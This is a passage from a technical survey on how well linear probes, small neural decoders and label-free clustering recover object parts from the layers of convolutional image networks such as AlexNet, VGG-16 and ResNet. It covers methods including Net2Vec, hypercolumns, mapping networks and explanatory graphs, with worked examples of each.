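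In another experiment, they used no trained classifier. They matched positions in two photographs of the same class by comparing layer-4 columns directly, with a penalty for uneven warping, and copied the keypoints across. This placed 24.9% of keypoints correctly, against 24.7% with SIFT and 19.9% for copying without any warp, so the raw distance between two columns is hardly a better guide to parts than SIFT. The large advantage over SIFT appears only in the test where a decoder learned which activations to weigh.

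### Net2Vec

Keypoints mark where a part is but not its outline. Fong and Vedaldi (2018), in *Net2Vec*, trained linear decoders to produce masks for 682 Broden concepts, including parts, from each convolutional layer of an AlexNet trained on ImageNet. Each concept has its own weights w, one for each filter:

$$M(x;w)=\sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\mathbb{1}[A_k(x)>T_k]\Big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

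A_k(x) is the activation map of filter k, and T_k is the threshold from Network Dissection, which the map exceeds at 0.5% of positions. The bracket is 1 where the map exceeds the threshold and 0 elsewhere. The decoder marks a position as part of the concept if M is above one half, which happens when the weighted sum is positive.

Negative weights let the decoder use one filter to cancel another's unwanted responses, which a group of filters could not do. Suppose one filter fires on wheels and clock faces, and another fires only on clock faces. With weights of 2 and −3, a wheel gives σ(2) = 0.88 and a clock face gives σ(2 − 3) = 0.27, so the decoder marks only the wheel.

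A wheel may fill just 2% of an image, so a decoder that never marked anything would be right about 98% of the pixels. Fong and Vedaldi correct for this by weighting the loss by size. They describe it as a cross-entropy over pixels, which in its standard form is

$$\mathcal{L}=-\sum_p\big[\alpha L_p\log M_p+(1-\alpha)(1-L_p)\log(1-M_p)\big],$$

where L_p is 1 if pixel p belongs to the concept and 0 if not, and α is 1 minus the average share of the image that the concept fills. For the wheel α is 0.98, so each wheel pixel counts 49 times as much as a pixel of anything else.

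They fitted the weights on one set of images and scored the masks on another, which makes their results more trustworthy than scores from the images used for fitting. But they computed the IoU only over images that contain the concept, so a wheel decoder that mistakes plates for wheels would not lose any score for doing so in images without wheels. Their scores are therefore not comparable with Network Dissection's threshold of 0.04, which applies to an IoU that includes false alarms from the whole collection.

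In a second version of the task, the decoder only predicts whether the concept appears anywhere in the image. It averages each activation map into one number, without applying a threshold, and feeds the averages to a linear probe.

In both tasks, scores generally rise with depth, with colours as the main exception, and learned combinations beat the best single filter on average from layer 1 onwards. For networks trained on labelled images, combining filters raised the scores two to four times. Fong and Vedaldi show the averages for parts as a chart, without printed values. They do print the share of all concepts for which the combination did at least as well as the best single filter:

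| Task | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawing a mask | 91.6% | 86.8% | 84.0% | 82.3% | 75.7% |
| Judging presence | 87.8% | 90.2% | 85.0% | 87.9% | 88.1% |

The first row probably falls because late maps are coarse, which matters only for drawing masks. If it fell because later layers give more concepts a filter of their own, the second row should fall as well, and it doesn't. Fong and Vedaldi, in *Supplementary Materials for ‘Net2Vec’*, report that most of the masks that failed to improve were for concepts that fill around 1% of the image. On the 13 by 13 map of layer 5, 1% of the image is less than two positions. Most of the others had too few training images, which led to overfitting.

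### How many filters a part needs

Fong and Vedaldi also retrained the layer-5 decoder on only the filters with the largest weights. The average mask score was highest with 8 filters for parts, 16 for objects and 128 for colours. The search in the previous section, which pooled boxes from layer 5, selected about 19 filters per part. In both methods, then, a part usually takes several filters but far fewer than all 256.

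The figure of 8 filters is approximate, because the nearest other settings tested were 4 and 16. It also depends on how the decoder was trained. The score for parts fell with more than 8 filters, even though a decoder with all 256 could copy the 8-filter solution by setting the other weights to zero. The decline must therefore come from training. Fong and Vedaldi suggest that learning becomes less stable with more weights to fit, especially for small concepts. In the presence task, most kinds of concept kept improving until around 50 filters.

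The threshold also limits the mask decoder. Each filter is on at 0.5% of positions, so on average only 1.3 of the 256 filters are on at each position. A filter that responds moderately to wheels contributes nothing, although an ordinary linear probe could use that response. A linear probe could also undo a rotation of the layer, which this decoder can't do because it applies the thresholds before the weights. The decoder's scores are therefore a conservative estimate of what is linearly decodable at layer 5.

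Fong and Vedaldi also treat the weights for each concept as a concept vector and compare the vectors' directions by their cosine, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Among the vectors trained to predict masks, the nearest to "wheel" is "bicycle" (0.86), followed by "motorbike" (0.66). Among those trained to predict presence, the nearest to "wheel" are "headlight" (0.66), "car" (0.53), "bicycle" (0.52) and "road" (0.51).

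A part decoder may detect something other than the part. A cosine of 0.86 means that the decoder for wheels relies on almost the same filters as the decoder for whole bicycles. It may well mark wheels by marking bicycles, and the scoring would penalise that only for the frame and saddle pixels it wrongly includes. In the presence task, a decoder can do well by detecting only the road. Fong and Vedaldi also clustered the presence vectors, and one cluster contained head, leg, torso, eye, ear, nose, neck, tail, muzzle and paw together with dog and cat.

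### Joining several layers

An early filter for upright bars locates a bar accurately but responds to both a horse's leg and a tree trunk. Late layers separate horses from trees but locate them only roughly. Hariharan, Arbeláez and colleagues (2014), in *Hypercolumns for Object Segmentation and Fine-grained Localization*, therefore gave the decoder several layers at once. Their hypercolumn for a pixel is the list of activations of all the units above it. In AlexNet, joining the pooled maps of layer 2 (256 numbers), layer 4 (384) and the second fully connected layer, fc7 (4,096), gives 4,736 numbers per pixel.

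The fc7 layer has no spatial map, so its 4,096 numbers are the same for every pixel. Hariharan and colleagues therefore divided the object's box into a grid of at most 10 by 10 cells and trained a separate linear classifier for each cell. The classifier for a cell near the top of the box can then learn that "head" is likely when the fc7 activations are typical of a standing person.

The test covered seven classes from PASCAL, with parts grouped into a few large ones such as head, torso and legs. Both decoders in the table below labelled parts within the same predicted object outline, so their scores differ only because of the part labels. The score is average precision, with an object counted as found if the correctly labelled overlap reaches half of the combined area.

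| Decoder input | Person | Horse | Cow | Sheep | Cat | Dog | Bird |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fc7 only | 21.9 | 16.6 | 14.5 | 38.9 | 19.2 | 8.5 | 15.4 |
| Joined layers | 28.5 | 27.8 | 21.5 | 44.9 | 30.3 | 14.2 | 14.2 |

Joining layers raised the score by 6.6 points on average, with birds as the exception. For keypoints on people, it raised the mean from 10.6 to 17.0, with an especially large gain for the left wrist, from 2.8 to 11.5.

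However, fc7 is a weak baseline for a localisation task because it has no separate activations for individual pixels. Its average of 19 on part labels must therefore come from the outline, the grid and the object's overall pose. Hariharan and colleagues don't report part scores for layer 4 alone, so part of the 6.6 points may come simply from adding any layer that has a map. They come closer to isolating the effect of joining layers in a test on whole-object outlines, where leaving out any one of the three layers made the result significantly worse.

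Joining layers adds no information, since AlexNet computes layer 4 and fc7 from layer 2, but it makes that information easier to read.

### Newer convolutional networks

Layer-by-layer part results are scarce for the networks that replaced AlexNet and VGG. *CE-FAM* (Kuroki and Yamasaki, 2025) provides some evidence on ResNet-50 and ResNet-18, whose blocks fall into four stages. Its decoder averages the maps of all four stages and passes the averages through a small neural network. Without part labels, the decoder learns to reproduce the output of CLIP, a model that places images and phrases in a shared space. Its output can therefore be used to score any phrase, such as "wheel", against an image. Kuroki and Yamasaki then weight the maps of each stage by how strongly each map affects the score, and the weighted sum shows where the wheel is.

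Kuroki and Yamasaki used masks from Broden only to test the result, on a scale where 0 is a random region and 1 is a perfect one. For parts in ResNet-50, the combined maps scored 0.316, compared with 0.265 for single filters chosen by CLIP-Dissect. These scores are inflated because the true mask was used to pick the best of four candidate regions. With only the top-ranked candidate, the combined maps scored 0.194 and the single filters 0.169, while in ResNet-18 the single filters were slightly ahead (0.199 against 0.190). That lead is doubtful because CLIP-Dissect skips concepts for which it finds no filter. When skipped concepts were counted as failures, 10.8% of cases scored above 0.5 with combined maps, compared with 3.1% with single filters.

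Stage 3, as well as stage 4 (the last), produced good regions for every kind of concept except colour. Resolution may again be the reason, since at the usual input size stage 3 has 14 by 14 maps and stage 4 has 7 by 7. Training the decoder on all four stages instead of just the last raised the average over all kinds of concept only from 0.348 to 0.361.

*DisParQ* (2026) reports part scores on PartImageNet, which adds part masks to ImageNet photographs. The mean IoU was 17.3 for a ResNet and 7.9 for a ConvNeXt, a more recent convolutional design. These scores come from PIP-Net, which retrains the network's last blocks and treats each channel of its output as a candidate part. They cover only one layer of the retrained network, so they don't show how scores vary across layers. They may also be lower than a frozen network would score. On DINOv2, a vision transformer, PIP-Net scored 21.8 with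 the network frozen and 12.5 after retraining.

Some recent work on part probes has moved to transformers. *What You Show Is Not What You Get* (2026), for example, fits linear part probes to the final block of SegGPT, a segmentation transformer. For convolutional networks, the most complete layer profiles still come from AlexNet.

### Where the profiles agree

The table shows the keypoint results alongside the average precision of filter groups from Gonzalez-Garcia and colleagues. The last three rows describe the network that Long and colleagues used.

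| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naming a keypoint, all classes (%) | 20 | 47 | 54 | 56 | 54 |
| Naming a cat keypoint (%) | 22 | 44 | 52 | 55 | 53 |
| Finding a part with filter groups (AP) | 9.6 | 14.4 | 19.1 | 21.1 | 24.2 |
| Finding a cat's eye with filter groups (AP) | 0.6 | 12.0 | 10.8 | 4.3 | 5.6 |
| Receptive field (pixels across) | 11 | 51 | 99 | 131 | 163 |
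| Step between positions (pixels) | 4 | 8 | 16 | 16 | 16 |
| Activations per position | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |

On average, layer 1 scores worst in both tests, and most of the improvement comes by layer 3. Net2Vec's scores also generally rise with depth. Scores for filter groups keep improving up to layer 5, but those for keypoint naming peak at layer 4.

The drop from 56 to 54 is small but probably real, because layer 5 scores lower than layer 4 in 18 of the 20 classes and ties with it in the other two. The drop may be due to the smaller input rather than a loss of information about parts, since layer 5 gives the SVM only 256 numbers and layer 4 gives it 384.

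Receptive field size could produce a similar rise and fall without any learning. SIFT scores rise from 45 to 51 and then fall to 44 as the patch grows, even though the descriptor stays the same. A patch that is too small shows a curve that could belong to anything, and one that is too large mixes the point with its surroundings. Comparing each layer with a SIFT patch of similar width (twice the radius) would be a fairer measure of what the layers add.

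| SIFT patch width (pixels) | SIFT accuracy | Layer of similar size | Accuracy of that layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 50% | Layer 2 (51 pixels) | 47% |
| 80 | 51% | Layer 3 (99 pixels) | 54% |
| 160 | 48% | Layer 5 (163 pixels) | 54% |

In this comparison the network's advantage over SIFT grows with depth, from −3 to 3 to 6 points. The network is equally accurate at layers 3 and 5, but SIFT has begun to lose accuracy at the patch size compared with layer 5. The patches match the receptive fields only roughly in width, because pixels near the centre of a receptive field affect a column more than those at the edge. Long and colleagues illustrated this by replacing each small patch of a photograph with the patches whose late-layer columns were most similar to its own. Other eyes replaced a cat's eyes in the right places, although each column's receptive field covered much more than an eye.

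The resolution of the map limits how accurately even a perfect decoder can find parts and draw masks. An eye of 16 by 16 pixels can straddle four cells of a map with a step of 16 pixels. A decoder that marks all four cells covers 32 by 32 pixels, for an IoU of 256/1,024, or 0.25. A wheel of 64 by 64 pixels, also shifted by half a cell, touches 5 by 5 cells, for an IoU of 4,096/6,400, or 0.64. If the step doubles to 32 pixels, the shifted wheel touches 3 by 3 cells, and its IoU falls to 4,096/9,216, or 0.44. Interpolating between positions raises these limits but does not remove them.

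Mask quality can therefore drop at a late layer just because the maps are smaller there. This may have happened in GoogLeNet, an earlier relative of Inception v3. Fong and Vedaldi found that two of its layers with 14 by 14 maps gave better masks than later layers with 7 by 7 maps. Either depth or resolution could explain this difference, but Fong and Vedaldi attribute GoogLeNet's worse performance than VGG-16 to resolution.

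Layers 3, 4 and 5 of AlexNet all have the same step, so resolution cannot explain differences among them. Receptive field size and the number of filters still can. An untrained network of the same design would share all three properties, so it is the natural control for these profiles.

The two cat rows show most clearly that the profile across layers depends on the decoder. Filter groups can hardly detect the cat's eye by layer 4, where linear probes identify cat keypoints best. The keypoints include more than eyes, but Long and colleagues also checked the left eye separately, by sliding the classifiers over a window of 21 by 21 pixels around it. The strongest responses of the classifiers trained on the network's features clustered close to the true point, often more tightly than the 16-pixel step, while those of the SIFT classifiers did not. A weighted sum of many filters can therefore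 still locate the eye from late layers. The weights may rely on the rest of the face rather than on the eye itself, since the receptive field at layer 4 is large enough to include both.

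## Small neural networks as decoders and the choice of layer

Small neural networks can find part information that linear probes miss. In the earlier toy case, a decoder with two ReLU units could solve a problem that no linear probe could. One argument for using such decoders is that the target network's own later layers also apply ReLUs, so they could do the same calculation. However, the decoder may work out the part itself instead of reading it from the layer. *What are They Thinking?* (2026), a study of language models, lists this as a common criticism of probing, and researchers still dispute how complex a decoder should be.

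### Mapping networks

In *Aligning Artificial Neural Networks and Ontologies towards Explainable AI* (2021), de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite built small decoders, which they call mapping networks, for three convolutional networks that classify drawings of trains. One network recognises trains of Type A, another Type B and the third Type C. Each was trained on 25,000 images labelled only for its own type, and is about 99% accurate.

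A train's type depends on its wagons. For example, a train is Type A if it is a "war train" or an "empty train". A war train has a reinforced car (a wagon with double walls) and a passenger car (a wagon with a circle inside). An empty train has nothing inside any of its wagons.

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried to decode eleven concepts. Four are about whether the train has a particular part: a freight wagon (one with shapes other than circles inside), a reinforced car, a long wagon or an open-roof car. The other seven are kinds of train. The decoder reports whether a concept applies to the picture but gives no location.

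De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite tried two decoders, a single neuron (a linear probe) and a network with layers of 10, 5 and 1 neurons. Each took about 10,500 activations as input, comprising the output of the convolutional layers and everything computed in the fully connected layers after them. They trained each decoder on 800 images, validated it on 200 more, and tested it on another 1,000. Half of the test images showed the concept, so guessing would score 50%.

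| Part | Target network | Accuracy, all inputs | Accuracy, selected inputs | Inputs selected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freight wagon | Type A | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| Freight wagon | Type B | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| Freight wagon | Type C | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
| Reinforced car | Type A | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Long wagon | Type C | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

The table makes decoding look slightly better than it is, because it covers only parts that were among the four best-decoded relevant concepts for each network. A concept is relevant if knowing it can help determine the train's type.

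The larger design has about 105,000 weights, far more than it needs to fit any 800 labels. Testing on new images rules out pure memorisation, but the decoder might still work out the part from general-purpose shape features. The best evidence against this is the comparison of the three target networks, since the drawings, labels and decoder designs are the same for all of them. Reinforced cars matter for Type A, and the decoders found them more accurately in the Type A network than in the other two. Open roofs matter for none of the types, and the decoders did not find them well in any network. A decoder that could work out a part from any reasonable set of features should have done so in all three networks.

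One weakness of the comparison is that a relevant concept also correlates with the network's answer. Suppose half of all images are Type A and half of those are war trains. In a balanced test of 1,000 images, all 500 war trains are Type A, and about a third of the other 500 are empty trains, which are also Type A. A decoder that copied the network's answer would get 500 + 333 images right, or 83%. The actual score for war trains was 97.2%, well above that, but 83% would be a fairer baseline than 50%. Such correlations can also make an irrelevant concept decodable. "Long train" has no bearing on Type C, yet the decoders found it in the Type C network, probably because most Type C trains in the data are long.

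To check what the decoders respond to, de Sousa Ribeiro and Leite slid a grey square across 100 images and recorded how the outputs of 12 mapping networks changed. One decoder for passenger cars changed its output when the square covered the wagon with the circle. A decoder for long wagons, given a train with two of them, changed its output only when the square partly covered both. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite could make sense of the pattern in 94% of the images, but they judged this by eye and knew what each decoder was meant to find, so the figure is probably too high. Still, this test checks more directly than accuracy does whether a decoder responds to the part or to something that tends to accompany it.

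It is unclear whether the hidden layers helped. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite argue that weighted sums are generally not enough for concepts like these, but they report only one score per concept, not one for each design. In *On Modifying the Perception of a Neural Network* (2025), they later looked at single neurons in a network trained on the Type A task. A linear classifier that read just one neuron was right 99% of the time for the reinforced car and 98% for the passenger car, averaged over the 20 best neurons. A non-linear decoder could therefore improve accuracy very little, at least for these parts.

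### Selecting the inputs

The last two columns of the table come from a search procedure called Input Reduce. It starts at the network's output and works backwards:

1. Take all the units of the current layer, together with the best set of units found so far.
2. Train a mapping network on them and measure its accuracy on the validation images.
3. Rank the units by how much disturbing each one affects the mapping network, and drop the lowest 20%.
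4. Repeat until accuracy stops improving for several rounds, then move one layer back.
5. Stop when a whole layer brings no improvement.

On average, the search kept 5% of the inputs with little change in accuracy. Four units were enough for the reinforced car, but the freight wagon needed hundreds or thousands. With four inputs, the larger decoder has only 111 weights, so a score of 99.3% is much harder to attribute to the decoder than the same score with 10,480 inputs.

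However, the search does not reliably show where in the network a part first becomes decodable. It starts at the end of the network and may stop before reaching the early layers, so it picks a late layer over an early one that would do equally well.

### How much data a decoder needs

*On the Performance of Concept Probing* (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) compared five kinds of decoder on eight image networks. The decoders were two linear models (logistic regression and ridge regression), decision trees, a neural network with ten hidden units, and a mapping network with automatically selected inputs. The image networks included the three train classifiers and a ResNet-50 trained to name the bird species in CUB-200-2011. The bird concepts were mostly properties of parts, such as a needle-shaped bill, a red throat or a yellow belly.

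For relevant concepts, accuracy began to level off at about 200 training images. With 250 images, the decoders reached 97.3% of their best accuracy on average. Decoders for irrelevant concepts needed more images and were still considerably less accurate.

The mapping network was significantly better than the other decoders on seven of the eight target networks, but its hidden units may not be the reason. It could combine units from several layers, whereas the others had to work with one layer at a time. It also had a penalty on large weights, as ridge regression does, and de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues found that decoders with such a penalty tended to do better, whether linear or not. Controlling the size of the weights may therefore matter more here than adding hidden units.

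They also tested whether taking the decoder's training images from the target network's own training set affects accuracy on new images. It made no significant difference for the train and traffic-sign networks. This slightly reduces the concern about the overlap between CUB and ImageNet, but that overlap also affects test images, and the experiment did not cover that case.

Wrong labels do more harm. Flipping 20% of the training labels at random lowered accuracy by 9.3% in relative terms, for example from 90% to about 82%. De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues then checked a sample of the CUB labels for eleven attributes by hand and found 18.2% of them wrong. Nearly all of these wrong labels marked an attribute as present when it wasn't visible in the photograph. Using the original labels lowered accuracy by 13.1%, more than the random errors did, because errors in the same direction don't cancel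 out. If photographs of a yellow-bellied species are labelled "yellow belly" even when the bird has its back to the camera, the decoder can learn to recognise the species instead of the belly.

Labels also limit what a decoder can discover, because probes can find only concepts that researchers were already looking for (*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, 2025).

### Rules built on decoded parts

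Once decoders have turned activations into named parts, a logical theory can combine the parts into an explanation. De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite did this for the trains with an ontology, a set of formal definitions of how the concepts relate. For one Type B image, the mapping networks classified the train as a long train and a freight train, but not as a passenger train. This justifies the network's answer because, by definition, a train that is both long and freight is a long freight train, and every long freight train is Type B.

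De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite looked for justifications for 1,000 images of each type. All the justifications found for an image were correct in 85.5% of cases for Type A, 94.2% for Type B and 90.6% for Type C. "Correct" means only that the decoders had identified the concepts correctly, not that the network reasoned this way. They compare the justifications to people rationalising a choice after making it. Editing activations through a decoder is a more direct test of whether the network uses a part.

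Another difficulty is that the concepts are often harder to learn than the classes they are supposed to explain (*Overlooked Factors in Concept-Based Explanations*, 2023). The freight wagon is a mild example, since the decoders identify it 94 to 97% of the time while the networks name the type correctly 99% of the time.

In *Expressive Explanations of DNNs by Combining Concept Analysis with ILP*, Rabold, Schwalbe and Schmid (2021) had a program learn the rules instead of writing them in advance. They made a set of "Picasso" faces by covering the features of real faces with a skin-like texture and pasting eyes, a nose and a mouth back on, either in the right places or mixed up. The two kinds of face therefore differ only in how the parts are arranged. AlexNet, VGG-16 and ResNeXt-50 (a later relative of ResNet-50) all learned to distinguish them with over 99% accuracy.

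The decoders for eyes, nose and mouth were linear, as in Net2Vec, but each took as input a window of neighbouring positions large enough to cover the part. Rabold and colleagues took the centre of the largest region in each mask, or the centres of the two largest for eyes, and worked out which parts were above or to the left of others. They passed these facts for 100 images to Aleph, a program that searches for logical rules. For VGG-16, Aleph found the rule that an image is a face if it has a nose above a mouth and some other part above the nose.

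On 1,998 test images, the rules agreed with VGG-16 99.60% of the time, with AlexNet 99.05% and with ResNeXt 99.75%. These figures are weak evidence about how the networks work inside, because each network is right on more than 99% of the images. A rule that described a correct face perfectly would agree with any of them at least that often, whatever their inner workings. The informative images are the ones a network gets wrong, and each network got fewer than 20 wrong.

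The agreement is better evidence about the part decoders, because the rules depend on positions and could hardly work this well unless the decoders usually put the parts in the right places. The masks were rough, with a dataset-wide IoU of 0.350 for eyes in VGG-16 and 0.302 in ResNeXt. But a mask with the wrong outline can still have its centre close enough to the right place to show that the nose is above the mouth.

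### Choosing a layer

Rabold and colleagues chose the best layer separately for each part and network. The eyes scored highest at layer 6 of 13 in VGG-16 and at block 7 of 16 in ResNeXt, and the nose scored highest at layer 2 in AlexNet. They conclude that fairly early layers represented the parts best, and that the best layer sometimes differed between parts.

This seems to conflict with the tests on photographs, where part scores mostly rose until layer 4 or 5 of AlexNet. The images may explain much of the difference, because a nose pasted onto a blank face is easy to find from its edges, and the decoder doesn't have to tell it apart from fur, leaves or other clutter. The maps at layer 6 of VGG-16 are also larger, at 56 by 56 compared with 14 by 14 in its last layers, which helps with small parts.

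Rabold and colleagues started from networks trained on ImageNet and, for the face task, retrained only the last two convolutional layers or blocks and the layers after them. The layers used to decode the eyes and nose came before these, so the decoders were reading general features from the ImageNet training rather than features learned for judging faces.

De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues made nearly the opposite choice in their study of training data. For the bird network, they read only from the last of its four stages because earlier stages did not yet seem to capture the concepts. To detect a bird attribute such as "red throat", the decoder must connect a colour with a particular part across photographs with varied poses, so it may well need later features than a decoder that detects a pasted nose.

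In *Concept Probing*, the same group (de Sousa Ribeiro, Leote and Leite, 2025) proposed a way to choose the layer automatically. They score each layer by how informative and how regular its representation is with respect to the concept, and they tested the method on several networks and datasets. Informativeness alone would be a poor criterion if it meant mutual information, because by the data processing inequality no layer can contain more information about the concept than the pixels do.

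The choice of layer matters for non-linear decoders too. Bíla and Farkaš (*In Search of Meaning*) trained support vector machines with curved boundaries on each layer of a three-layer network for handwritten digits. Average accuracy on four visual patterns rose towards the output, so even these flexible classifiers benefited from the network's processing. But the patterns are associated with particular digits, and the pilot study did not control for this, so the rise may simply reflect the network getting better at separating digits.

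Picking the layer with the highest test score and reporting that score overstates the decoder's accuracy. Suppose a decoder's true accuracy is 80% at each of 16 layers, and a researcher tests it on 100 images. Each measured score will typically be off by about 4 points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 16 scores will be about 87% on average. The researcher might report that the part is best read from layer 9, with 87% accuracy, although all the layers are equally good. In practice, the layers share test images, so their errors are partly correlated and the overstatement is smaller.

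The more neurons there are to choose from, the more chance inflates the best scores. The single-neuron study of trains had about 2 million neurons to choose from. For the long wagon and the open-roof car, which are irrelevant to Type A, the 20 best neurons averaged 60% and 61%. If the outputs of 2 million neurons were independent random guesses on 400 images, and the same images were used to choose and score the neurons, the best 20 would also average about 61%. Those scores are therefore not evidence that any neuron responds to long wagons or open roofs. Chance cannot explain the 99% for reinforced cars.

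Researchers can avoid an inflated score by choosing the layer on validation images and reporting its accuracy on new ones, as Input Reduce does for units. Even then, it can be misleading to say that the part is located in the best layer. If three neighbouring layers score 84, 85 and 84%, the middle one may score highest again on new images, but the part would not be located only there. Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*, makes a similar objection to the search for a "best layer" in language models, where concepts form gradually over a range of layers. The best layer can also change with the decoder, as it did for the bicycle wheel. Reporting the accuracy of every layer with error bars, ideally for more than one decoder, supports a claim about depth much better than reporting only the best layer.

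## Finding parts without part labels

Most of the decoders described so far learned from part labels, so they could only find parts that somebody had already marked. Researchers can also look for recurring patterns in the activations first, then check whether those patterns match parts that people name.

Simon and Rodner (2015), in *Neural Activation Constellations*, used single filters to find parts without part labels. For each image, they took the position of the strongest activation in a filter's map as a guess at the location of some part. This is fast, but it assumes that each filter detects one part, and tests on single filters have found few that do.

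The methods below replace this assumption with others. Clustering assumes very little about parts. The explanatory graph assumes that parts keep a stable layout, and the explainer network learns to produce maps that look like part detections. Stronger assumptions give tidier parts but make it harder to tell whether the parts came from the network or from the method.

### Clustering activations

In *Unsupervised learning of object semantic parts from internal states of CNNs*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2015) assumed only that positions showing the same part have similar activations across all the filters of a layer. Their target network was a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. They gave it photographs of cars, aeroplanes, bicycles, motorbikes, buses and trains, cropped to each object's bounding box, and treated each class separately.

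Most of Wang and colleagues' results come from pool4, the pooling layer after VGG-16's fourth block, where each position has a vector of 512 activations, one per filter. They scaled each vector to length 1, ignored its position in the image, and grouped the vectors with k-means. K-means assigns each vector to the nearest of K centres, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats. They started with as many centres as filters and then merged similar clusters, which left 176 clusters for cars and between 201 and 257 for each of the other classes.

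The scaling matters because the same part can produce stronger or weaker activations. Suppose there are two filters, and their activations are (4, 2) for a brightly lit wheel, (2, 1) for a wheel in shadow and (3, 3) for a door handle. The lit wheel is 2.2 away from the shadowed one but only 1.4 away from the handle, so k-means might well group it with the handle. After scaling, the two wheels are at the same point and the handle is 0.32 away. Wang and colleagues found this step critical, and they suggest that the direction of the activation vector, rather than its length, carries the visual information.

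To use a cluster as a part detector, they measured the distance between its centre c and the scaled activations ĥ at each position. Because ĥ has length 1,

$$\|\hat h-c\|^2 = 1+\|c\|^2-2\,c\cdot\hat h,$$

so the distance is short exactly when the weighted sum c·ĥ is large. A cluster is therefore very close to a linear probe, except that its weights are an average of activations instead of the result of training on labels. Wang and colleagues also trained a linear SVM on labelled keypoints. It reads the same kind of activations in nearly the same way, so its lead over the clusters gives a good idea of what the labels add.

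The keypoints included a car's wheels, headlights and windscreen. A detection counted as correct if it was close enough to the labelled point, for example within 56 pixels. The shorter side of each crop was 224 pixels, so a random guess in a square crop would be right about one time in five for a point near the middle. These scores are not comparable with the box APs in earlier sections.

| Mean AP for keypoints | Car | Motorbike | Bicycle | Bus | Train | Aeroplane |
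|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best cluster | 45 | 45 | 50 | 49 | 30 | 30 |
| SVM trained on labels | 58 | 56 | 57 | 68 | 49 | 53 |

The best single filters averaged 38 for cars and 35 for motorbikes, so the clusters were 7 and 10 points better. For each keypoint, Wang and colleagues reported whichever cluster or filter had the highest AP. That choice needs part labels, and some of the winners may have scored well by chance. But chance should have helped the filters more, since there were 512 of them to choose from and only 176 car clusters. Even with 64 clusters, the average for cars was 40. A more serious objection is that Wang and colleagues fitted the clusters to cars alone, while the filters came from training on all of ImageNet, so some of the clusters' lead may come from specialising in cars.

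Clusters did almost as well as the SVM for car wheels (92 against 97) but far worse for headlights (41 against 76). The SVM's score shows that headlights are linearly decodable, so the clustering failed to isolate them. Failing to find a part with a label-free method is therefore only weak evidence that the layer lacks it.

Wang and colleagues compared three layers, but only for cars. The clusters averaged 45 at pool4 and 47 at pool5, which follows the last block. They did worse at pool3, where the receptive field is too small to cover most parts. Wheels scored higher at pool4 (92 against 83) and windscreens at pool5 (61 against 51). Wang and colleagues attribute this to the size of the parts, but headlights don't fit that explanation, because they are small and scored higher at pool5 (55 against 41).

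The number of clusters may matter more than the layer. With all 512 clusters at pool4, before any merging, headlights scored 53 and the average for cars rose to 48. The 56-pixel limit also hides the disadvantage of the coarser pool5 map, where neighbouring positions are 32 pixels apart. A two-point difference between these layers is therefore weak evidence of where parts are represented.

Keypoints cover only a small portion of a vehicle, so Wang and colleagues labelled about 10,000 images more densely, with 35 parts for cars and 17 for aeroplanes. On these labels, the clusters beat single filters by 53 to 36 for cars, 37 to 28 for aeroplanes, 83 to 75 for bicycles, 67 to 53 for motorbikes and 53 to 43 for buses. The labels may suit the clusters particularly well. One car label, "front bumper and ground", describes how a patch looks from one viewpoint more than it describes a part, and many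 clusters are also specific to one viewpoint.

With the denser labels, Wang and colleagues could test which parts each cluster responds to. They matched each cluster to the group of up to four parts that it detected best. Most clusters matched one, two or three parts, and some matched four. Parts that share a cluster usually look alike, such as the side and front windows of a car. Matching clusters to groups raised the scores considerably, but some of that rise was bound to happen, because 35 car parts can form 59,535 groups of up to four and a larger group offers more chances to be right. The similar look of the grouped parts is better evidence for the matches than the higher scores.

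Other clusters matched the background, such as the sky behind aeroplanes or the tracks under trains. There were at least four times as many clusters as labelled parts, and several clusters often covered different areas of one part. So the clusters correspond to recurring patches, only some of which are parts that people name.

Wang and colleagues don't compare VGG-16 with an untrained network, so their scores don't show how much of the grouping comes from training. Control tasks can't replace this comparison because clustering uses no labels.

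### The explanatory graph

Clustering ignores regularities in position, such as a horse's ear always being near the top of its head. *Interpreting CNN Knowledge Via An Explanatory Graph* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2018) uses this kind of regularity to separate parts that share a filter. *Explanatory Graphs for CNNs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2018) gives a fuller account with more comparisons.

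A filter that responds to both the head and the neck of a horse has two peaks in its map, and the graph has a separate node for each of these patterns. For VGG-16, the graph covers convolutional layers 9, 10, 12 and 13, with 40 nodes for each filter in the lower two layers and 20 in the upper two. Each layer has 512 filters, so the graph has 61,440 nodes.

Every node V has a usual position μ_V and links to 15 nodes in the next layer of the graph above it. If a linked node V′ turns up at position p_V′ in a new image, the expected position of V is

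$$p_{V'}+(\mu_V-\mu_{V'}).$$

Each link contributes a bell-shaped probability around the position it predicts, and the graph combines all 15 into P(x | V), the probability of finding node V at position x. The node's location in the image is the position where the product of the activation and P(x | V) is highest.

Suppose an ear node usually lies 10 pixels to the right of a head node and 20 pixels above it. In a new photograph, the head is at (140, 80), with the second coordinate measured down from the top, so the ear should be near (150, 60). The ear's filter has a peak of strength 3 at (152, 63) and a peak of strength 5 on a paw at (60, 150). With a spread of 20 pixels, the factor for position is about 0.98 at the first peak and practically zero at the second. The node therefore selects the ear, even though the filter's activation is stronger on the paw.

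To fit the graph, Zhang and colleagues treat each activation map as a cloud of points that is denser where the activation is stronger. They look for the positions and links that make all the clouds most probable. The fitting starts at the top layer and works downwards, and in each layer it repeats two steps 20 times:

1. Work out which node best accounts for each activation, and shift the nodes' usual positions to fit better.
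2. Choose for each node the 15 links that best predict where its activations occur.

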